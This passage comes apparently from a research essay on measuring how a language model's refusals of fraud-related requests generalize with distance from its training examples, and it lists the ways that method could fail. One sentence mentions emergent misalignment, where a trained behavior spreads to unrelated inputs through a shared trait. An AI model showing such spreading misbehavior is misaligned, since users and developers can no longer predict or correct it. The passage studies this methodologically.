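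If people's judgments of fraud predicted refusals well and distance did not improve the prediction, the model would be acting as if it followed a rule. The experimenter could still plot its responses, but the useful result would be where refusals begin or end. Distance would also be the wrong explanation if more distant training examples repeatedly suppressed a behavior better than closer ones, as in Anthropic's experiment. Emergent misalignment raises the same difficulty, since a behavior can spread through a shared trait to inputs that otherwise have almost nothing in common with the training data.

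Large differences between training runs would also limit the method. If refusal rates at the same distance varied as much from run to run as they did between near and distant requests, a gradient measured on one model would be little help in predicting the gradient of another, though a developer could still use it for the model it came from. And if refusal rates, refusal probabilities and human judges ranked the same replies differently, there would be no single response to plot.

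Some failures would be easy to repair. Experimenters can handle one-way transfer by giving each language its own strength, a plateau by adding an edge to the curve, and differences between subjects by fitting each subject separately. But every repair adds adjustable numbers, and with enough of them the curve will fit almost anything. A repaired curve should therefore predict results on new requests before anyone relies on it.
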